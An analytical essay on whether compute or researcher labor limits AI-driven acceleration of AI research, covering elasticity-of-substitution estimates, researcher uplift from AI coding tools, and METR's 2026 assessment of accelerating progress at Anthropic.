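AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and human coders move to the tasks it can't do. The model's default ρ across tasks is −2 (σ = 0.33), so the slowest tasks limit the speed of coding. If AI does half of the tasks instantly, total coding labor rises at most 2.8-fold, and if it does nine tenths, at most 32-fold. Because coders working in parallel get in one another's way, the model then takes roughly the square root of coding labor. This reduces the two gains to 1.7-fold and 5.6-fold.

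Coding labor and experiment compute then combine into experiment throughput with a ρ of about −0.155. This value is within Forethought's preferred range and close enough to zero that METR (2026) likened the project's assumption to Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights, the two gains in coding labor would multiply throughput by about 1.29 and 2.2, and unlimited coding labor would multiply it by nearly 90. The project is very unsure of the last figure, and its 90 percent interval for how much unlimited coding labor could speed up research runs from 2 to 201, about the same as the range between Epoch AI's and Forethought's positions.

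The project expects better coding to matter less and less as limited experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Progress can keep accelerating through better research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In the model, taste multiplies experiment throughput outside the CES function, so fixed compute does not cap the gains from better taste. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as a median one, and that AI systems can go well beyond that.

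For this reason the model can produce an explosion even though σ is below 1 at both of its lower levels. Let β be 1−φ, as before, and let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Progress accelerates through taste alone if m > β. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, the condition is φ + m > 1 instead of φ > 1. Under one of the project's parameter sets, this condition has a 38 percent chance of holding. In simulations where it doesn't hold, the explosion can stall until more compute arrives.

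How much AI systems' taste will improve is therefore at least as important as ρ, and the evidence about it is weaker. The model assumes that taste keeps multiplying the value of each experiment far beyond the human range, an extrapolation from differences among people. It also keeps the mix of research fixed. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, adjusted its 43 percent chance that superintelligence follows within three years of full coding automation up to 60 percent. One of his main reasons was that labs with vast amounts of labor can turn to research that needs less compute.

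## What do spending and staffing records show about compute and researchers?

Epoch AI took its value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, from manufacturing, and Forethought relied largely on judgment. Whitfill and Wu instead estimated σ from how much four AI companies chose to spend each year on chips and on people. One version of their calculation implies that compute and labor are easy substitutes, and the other implies that they are perfect complements.

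### How a change in prices reveals σ

A company that minimizes its costs matches the ratio of its inputs' marginal values to the ratio of their prices. For a CES function with weight γ on compute, this condition becomes

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ))

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The last term is a constant. If we plot compute per employee against the wage relative to the price of compute, both on logarithmic scales, the slope of the line is σ. A slope below 1 means that spending on compute falls relative to spending on wages as compute gets cheaper, and a slope above 1 means that it rises.

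This method assumes that companies minimize their costs and that only prices change how much compute they want per employee. Most of the method's problems come from the second assumption.

### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu collected records for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. The headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include all staff, not only researchers. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used staff spending in the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps with data from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price per operation of the chips each company probably used.

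For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for the notable models each company trained in a year. They had no records of research compute, so they set it to one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input is research compute. It is −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when the input is near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute of the frontier training run. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case. When Whitfill and Wu also allowed for errors in their data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. Two standard errors above −0.10 is then about 0.7, the value for manufacturing that Epoch AI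 had used.

The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The price of an experiment rose because frontier training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Over the same period, wages became a smaller share of spending. Measured against the falling price of compute, this is what we would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. Measured against the rising price of experiments, labor became relatively cheap and its share still fell, which implies that experiments and labor are complements.

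The two values have opposite implications for an overhang. With a σ of 2.58 and equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labor raises research effort 35-fold on the same chips. A tenfold increase in compute then raises effort by only 30 percent, compared with 4.6-fold without the extra labor. Abundant AI researchers would make new chips less valuable for research, and no overhang would build up.

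If σ is zero, a hundredfold increase in labor adds nothing to research effort until the number of near-frontier experiments rises, and effort then rises in proportion to that number. More chips would not put the extra labor to use if the frontier run grew as fast as research compute, because the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same. The lab would have to move chips from training to experiments, stop enlarging its frontier run, or learn to extrapolate from smaller runs.

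Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Prices adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

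The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.89 doesn't fit that description. An elasticity below 1 would make compute and labor gross complements, and with a standard error of 0.10, we can't distinguish this estimate from 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. Pricing compute differently is therefore enough to remove the evidence that the two inputs are strong substitutes.

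### What the estimate for near-frontier experiments measures

The low estimate has a more basic problem, which follows from setting research compute to a fixed fraction of training compute. To estimate σ for near-frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation

ln(K_res/H) = c + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln K_tra

where c is a constant and K_tra is training compute. Since K_res is always K_tra/3, the left side equals ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln H. Training compute is now on both sides. The regression gives ln K_tra a coefficient of its own, so it can match the ln K_tra on the left exactly, and the constant absorbs ln 3. Only headcount is left for the relative price to explain:

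ln H = c′ − σ ln(w/r) + b ln K_tra

The estimate of σ therefore measures how headcount responds to relative prices, with the sign reversed. A value of −0.10 means that when labor became 10 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies with the same training compute had about 1 percent more staff. The estimate does not measure how companies adjusted their research compute.

The regression also explains 98 percent of the variation in compute per employee, but much of this fit is automatic because compute per employee includes training compute.

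For the same reason, a test that Whitfill and Wu suggest can't show which version is right. They argue that if raw compute were the correct input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. But when research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, adding training compute removes research compute from the calculation, so the estimate could change a lot whichever input is correct.

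The estimate of 2.58 uses the same one-third assumption. It equals the response of training compute to relative prices minus the response of headcount. Companies had reasons to enlarge their training runs that had little to do with how chips and people combine in research, mainly that larger models performed better. An estimate that reflects this growth can be well above 1 even if researchers can't replace experiments at all.

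The near-frontier model also predicts that the coefficient b on training compute equals σ, which the regression did not impose. Under the one-third assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, but each one gets more expensive. A company that can substitute labor for experiments will therefore hire more people per experiment. If σ were zero, headcount would stay constant.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, while training compute across the field has grown four- to fivefold a year. If wages stay level and compute becomes 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the price of a near-frontier experiment rises three- to fourfold a year relative to wages. Headcount growth of two- to threefold then implies a σ between about 0.5 and 1. This calculation is rough and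 relies on the same doubtful assumption that the number of experiments is constant, but it suggests that the model's estimate of near-perfect complements depends on which part of the data we use to calculate σ.

### How much compute goes to research

If the one-third figure is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the constant in the regression absorbs the error. But Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changes with prices over time.

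Better figures are now available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI does not use the split between research and training behind the one-third figure, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final training runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

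For each dollar spent on final runs, the companies spent about $9, $3 and $7 on other research compute, instead of a third of a dollar. The gap in actual computation is probably smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The estimate for MiniMax also depends heavily on one video model. Without it, the company's share for final runs is about 12 percent, like Z.ai's.

The ratio can also change quickly within a company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Whitfill and Wu's data end before this change, but similar changes may have happened earlier.

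Suppose that the ratio of research to training compute rose tenfold while compute became a hundred times cheaper relative to labor. If that ratio depended on the price of compute rather than the size of training runs, both estimates of σ would be too low by about 0.5. After correction, compute and labor would still be substitutes in one version. In the other, they would change from near-perfect complements to inputs with a moderate σ of 0.4.

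Both estimates have other weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally productive, assume that the share who are researchers never changed, and had to guess which chips each company used in each year. They also assume that AI did no research work before 2025. Repeating the analysis for later years would require counting AI systems as labor, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute AI companies use to run them for research.

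### Substitution and technical change look alike

Companies may use more compute per employee because compute got cheaper, or because technology changed how useful compute is relative to labor. Spending records show only the combined result, and better records would not separate the two causes.

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor, and companies end up with a hundred times as much compute per employee. If technology didn't change how useful compute is relative to labor, σ must be 2. But any other value except 1 also fits if technology changed that usefulness by the right amount.

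| σ | Change in the usefulness of a unit of compute, relative to labor, that fits the same records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100-fold fall |
| 0.5 | 1,000-fold fall |
| 1.5 | 10-fold rise |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 3-fold fall |

When σ is below 1, companies buy more compute as it becomes less useful, because they need more of it to do the same job and can't easily use people instead. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version works this way. As frontier runs grow, each chip covers a proportionally smaller part of a near-frontier experiment, so it becomes less useful. Their raw-compute version assumes no such change. The two estimates rest on different assumptions about technology, and we can't tell from the records alone which is right.

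Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, trace the general result to a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez. The proof shows that we can't separately identify σ and the bias of technical change without assuming something about technology, even with complete records of an economy's inputs, output and prices over time. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone. Prices and quantities can change because demand shifted or because supply did.

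Many studies of capital and labor separate substitution from technical change by assuming that technical change follows a steady trend. Grossman and Oberfield object that this assumes the problem away. The trend may also absorb the long-run response to prices, leaving only the short-run response, which is usually weaker. Stewart and Li applied a more flexible method to Canadian data from 1961 to 2012, but several sets of values fitted the data well locally, and they could not clearly separate substitution from technical change. They had unified official statistics, while the data for AI cover at most eleven years per company and are partly guessed.

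One solution is to use price changes that have nothing to do with technology. Whitfill and Wu tried this with local skilled wages, which affect what a company pays its staff but probably not how it does research. Their results barely changed. This doesn't address the missing data on research compute, however, which they still set to one third of training compute.

### Estimates from factories and from other research

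This approach is better suited to manufacturing, which has many plants in places with different wages. Grossman and Oberfield cite a 2019 study by Devesh Raval that used local changes in labor supply and found a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 between capital and labor within a plant. Because production also shifts between plants, σ is higher for the whole sector. Oberfield and Raval combined both effects in a 2014 working paper, the source of Epoch AI's value of 0.7. The published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

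These estimates are more credible than those for AI companies because they don't rely on assumptions about how technology changed over time. But it is doubtful whether they apply to AI research, since a factory's machines and an AI lab's experiments serve very different purposes.

Research in other fields is a closer comparison. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labor in the United States from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure output. The data are a single national time series, so the estimate depends on how they modeled changes in research productivity. If σ for AI research is in the same range and compute and labor have equal weights, adding labor while compute stays fixed could raise the speed of research to at most 5 to 16 times today's.

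Most studies find that σ between capital and labor is below 1. Grossman and Oberfield describe an exception, a 2014 study by Karabarbounis and Neiman that compared long-run changes across countries and found a value above 1. Later work that made different data choices and adjusted for interest rates put the value slightly below 1.

No better estimate for AI research had appeared by September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive and list no newer ones. Their own calculation avoids σ. It needs only how strongly each input affects research now, which should be reflected in the input's share of spending if companies minimize costs. They cite an estimate that researcher salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models, which is roughly consistent with the two-thirds weight some forecasts give compute.

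However, we can't infer σ from a share at one date. We would need to see how the share changes as one input becomes more abundant, and few companies publish the figures. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate staffing from Anthropic's other expenses.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Researchers could avoid the problem of technical change by experimentally varying the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. With random assignment, differences in output could not come from better teams attracting more chips. Such a trial would be expensive, and they cite no past examples. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials.

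An easier suggestion is to ask managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If σ is below 1, the first two answers multiplied together are smaller than the third. The product equals the third answer if σ is 1 and is larger if σ is above 1. This holds whatever the weights on the inputs, and even if parallel work causes duplication.

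But doublings are too small to give a clear answer. With equal weights and no duplication, doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Multiplying the gain from doubling only compute by the gain from doubling only researchers gives 1.91 if ρ is −0.4 and 2.12 if ρ is 0.5, so managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within about 5 percent. For tenfold increases, the products are 6 and 19, compared with a gain of 10 from increasing both inputs. That difference would be easy to see, but few managers have experienced a tenfold change in only one input.

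A trial could also use AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues propose as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. Some recent benchmarks record how much compute agents use, but the agents chose the amount themselves. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. Agents that used more did not tend to produce better models. GPU-hours had a correlation of −0.21 with human ratings and −0.01 with benchmark progress. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above those of two agents that used about 1,000. The agents differ in skill, though, so a good agent may have needed less compute.

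*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) controls for the agent and underlying model by comparing repeated runs that share both. Across 312 runs, those that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. This doesn't show that compute caused the higher scores, because an agent whose search is going well may run for longer and so use more compute.

A proper test would have experimenters set the budget. *RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment for this, in which an agent spends a fixed budget on generating data, training models and evaluating them, and experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. Doing so would measure the output elasticity of compute. To measure σ, experimenters would also have to vary the amount of AI labor, for example by running one agent in some trials and ten in others, and check whether extra compute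 brings a larger percentage gain when there are more agents. Results from small models might not carry over to frontier labs, where a lack of near-frontier experiments could be the bottleneck.

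## What happened when AI tools made coding labor abundant?

Anthropic went through something close to one of these experiments in 2026, when AI tools greatly reduced the labor needed to write code. The change wasn't randomly assigned, though, and other inputs grew at the same time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. By the company's count, the code merged per contributor per day was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times in the second.

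If a shortage of coding labor had been limiting AI progress, AI coding tools should have let researchers use spare chips and test untested ideas. The size of the gain depends on how easily code substitutes for a researcher's other work, and on how easily research labor substitutes for compute.

### Why eight times the code means about 2.8 times the output

An eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold increase implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's output. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

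Kwa imagines a researcher who spent half the day coding before AI and the other half thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. AI multiplies the code written per hour by g and doesn't speed up anything else. Code and other work combine in a CES function with elasticity σ, and the researcher divides the day to get the most output. The uplift U and the growth in code output M are then

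U = [½ g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic reported M = 8, so each value of σ fixes g and U.

| σ between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code adds little, so researchers move their time to other work. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI speeds up coding enormously, which frees enough hours to nearly double the time spent on other work. When σ is high, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a modest speedup is enough to produce the eightfold rise. The uplift is about 2.8 in both cases.

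The uplift estimates for different values of σ agree because code output grew eightfold. For σ near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If code output had grown twentyfold, the uplift would be 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. Kwa's estimate will therefore depend more on σ if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

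The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI affects the uplift more than σ does. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is M raised to that share, so a share of 30 percent gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70 percent gives 4.3. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable.

The code figure also puts a lower limit on σ. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions (the Leontief case), instant coding could at most double output, as in the earlier ten-day project, so researchers could use at most twice as much code as before. They wrote eight times as much, which rules out this case, provided they had a use for it all. One reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong pointed out that the limit depends on this condition, which could fail if code takes almost no effort to write.

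Values of σ slightly above zero are possible but imply an odd division of working time. At σ = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would spend 3.5 percent of their time coding, at 114 times the old speed. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that they code less than 23 times as fast as before and spend more than 17 percent of their time on it, which implies a σ of at least 0.5. Both limits are judgments, and a record of how the researchers spend their time would test them. If they still spend half of it coding, σ is about 1.

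This σ describes a researcher's own tasks. It doesn't tell us how well research labor substitutes for compute.

### Code that is worth less than it used to be

In Kwa's first model, every line of code is equally valuable and equally easy for AI to write. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, so he also tried a version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and sets the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, this version implies that AI now makes low-stakes coding 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.5. Over the range of time shares that Kwa finds plausible, the uplift runs from 2.3 to 2.7.

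AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten open-source developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of 2, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when the multiple was 2.5. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 must mostly have another cause.

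Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa reports that people at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. In the CES function, each additional unit of code already adds less, so low-value code lowers the estimate further only if people write more code than is worth their time. They might do so because coding with AI is fun, or because they misjudge how much it helps. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

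Kwa's central estimate after these corrections is about 2.5, from coding tools alone. Self-reports are higher or lower depending on the question. Participants in METR's May 2026 survey thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but their median estimate of the speedup was 3 (METR, 2026). Anthropic's staff gave a median of 4 for output in March 2026.

Taken literally, a productivity uplift of 4 is a strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a company with this uplift would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and while thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's tools were that useful.

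### From researcher uplift to research speed

If compute is fixed, a 2.83-fold uplift speeds up research less than 2.83-fold unless chips were in surplus. Greenblatt suggests a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of about 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, which gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The table uses the same weights for the other functional forms, including those with the AI Futures Project's ρ of −0.155 and Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ. It leaves out any loss from duplicated work.

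| Labor and compute combine as | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief, inputs in balance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 1.68 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| CES, ρ = −0.155 | 1.74 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.77 | 3.5 | 45 |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 1.92 | 5.1 | 380 |
| Leontief, ample spare compute | 2.83 | 10 | 1,000 |

At the uplift Kwa infers, the four middle rows lie between 1.68 and 1.92. We would have to measure research speed to within about 2 percent to distinguish ρ = −0.155 from Cobb-Douglas, and the uplift is far more uncertain than that. The two forms differ by a factor of 2.5 at a thousandfold uplift, but no company is near that point. Present data could at best exclude the two Leontief rows.

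The conversion also explains how Anthropic could report a large rise in code but only a modest rise in speed. In its April 2026 document on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described AI's effect on the overall pace of progress as far less than a doubling. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

### How fast Anthropic's models have been improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. This gave METR a chance to measure the pace of progress directly, and it reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

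*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports an estimate based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

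When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration at Anthropic is an error.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

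Anthropic gave a lower estimate in its public August report, which stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

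Doubling the pace of capability progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Capability also grows because training runs get bigger, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which assumes that they supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain. With equal exponents on labor and compute, the required productivity uplift is the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks that today's uplift may need to be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

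Those numbers are far above Kwa's. If the uplift were still 2.83 and compute had stayed on its earlier trend, algorithms would improve 1.77 times as fast and capability only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Timing could explain part of the gap, since Kwa's data end in June and Anthropic's internal models have improved since then. AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa sets to zero, could explain part of it too.

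Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were also surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. They now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

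On Cotra's assumptions about the share of algorithms, a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration means that algorithms improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast. With compute on its old path, this requires an uplift of 3.7 to 4.9 under Cobb-Douglas, 3.9 to 5.4 at ρ = −0.155 and 4.5 to 6.9 at ρ = −0.4. All of these are within the range of current estimates of the uplift, so they don't settle which of these three functions is right. At ρ = −1, a 2.05-fold speedup would take an uplift of about 14, and a 2.4-fold speedup would be impossible, because unlimited labor could speed up research at most 2.2-fold.

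That agrees with Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*. He argues that a doubling driven by labor rules out the strong views on compute bottlenecks that he has seen economists endorse. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear somewhat later, which he had always considered the most plausible kind. His argument assumes that only labor accelerated and that compute kept growing at its old rate.

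### Did research compute grow too?

Tadepalli (2026) disputes that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, each unit of research compute becomes more valuable because there are more good experiments to run. A company that wants faster progress should therefore give its researchers more chips.

With output equal to L^0.55 × K^0.45, the marginal value of compute is 0.45 × (L/K)^0.55. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it responds to a rise in effective labor by adding compute until this value returns to its old level, which happens when K has grown by the same factor as L. Tripling effective labor then triples research speed, whereas with fixed compute it would multiply research speed by only 1.8. In logarithms, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Applying this split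 to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, 44 percent of the acceleration comes from AI and 36 percent from extra research compute.

The result does not depend much on assuming a Cobb-Douglas production function. In any production function with constant returns, scaling both inputs by the same factor leaves their ratio and the output elasticities unchanged. Labor's share of the gain therefore equals its initial elasticity.

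The price of compute is the weak point. A lab that wants more chips for research has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that Tadepalli concedes this. If the cost of an extra chip rose 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute, the lab would add only about 0.3 percent more compute for each percent of extra labor, and labor would account for about 80 percent of the combined gain from labor and compute.

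Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made the researchers more productive, then AI also caused the extra compute, and METR's 80 percent could be right. Tadepalli's split is instead about how much of the acceleration would have happened if compute had stayed on its old path. That is the relevant question for a software-only singularity, and for his conclusion that the split is a reason to favor regulations that restrict research compute.

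Public spending figures can't show whether Anthropic's research compute grew faster once AI coding tools arrived. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic also had the income to buy more, with revenue growing about tenfold a year according to Todd (2026) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But total spending includes the chips that serve customers, so research compute could have grown faster or slower than the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates compute, and gives a snapshot. A series of such snapshots would show whether growth in research compute sped up when the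 tools arrived.

If Tadepalli is right, we can learn much less about the production function from the acceleration. When labor and compute both rise 2.05- to 2.4-fold above their old paths, research speeds up by the same factor under every production function with constant returns to scale, including Leontief. The required uplift falls to between 2.05 and 2.4, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, so his low figure and METR's high one no longer conflict.

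### What a release of stored compute would have looked like

Suppose that Anthropic had entered 2026 with more research chips than its staff could keep busy, and that labor and chips combined in the Leontief form. Each percent of uplift would then have raised research speed by one percent until the spare chips ran out, after which further uplift would have added nothing. If the chips could support 2.2 times the old workload, for example, research would have sped up at most 2.2-fold. Algorithms would have improved faster, but they would not have suddenly become better on the day the tools arrived.

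Whether research speed rose in step with uplift depends on which estimate of uplift is right. If uplift was 12, as staff report, algorithmic progress sped up by far too little, a factor of 2.05 to 2.4, for the company to have had ample spare compute. If uplift was 2.5, research speed rose almost in proportion, which fits either the company putting spare chips to use or Tadepalli's account, in which it added new ones.

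Anthropic probably didn't have a large stock of idle chips. It could have used spare research chips to serve customers, yet in 2026 it was renting another company's whole data center. Staff accounts suggest that coding labor was no longer scarce. One researcher in Barlark's summary told METR that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, and another described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. Researchers may therefore have used the coding tools to work through a backlog of untested ideas, though nobody outside the company knows how long that backlog is.

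Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The internal models that METR added to the chart don't fit that pattern, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well.

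A jump at Mythos would be weak evidence of stored compute. Mythos is a larger model family than Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest, so a bigger training run could produce the same jump through the capability function. Extra research effort should produce the steeper slope afterwards, whether that effort came from spare chips, new chips or labor alone.

A stock of spare chips or untested ideas would eventually run out, and the slope would then fall back. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public data therefore show faster progress with no sign yet of a limit, but we can't use them to distinguish the use of spare compute from ordinary growth in both inputs.
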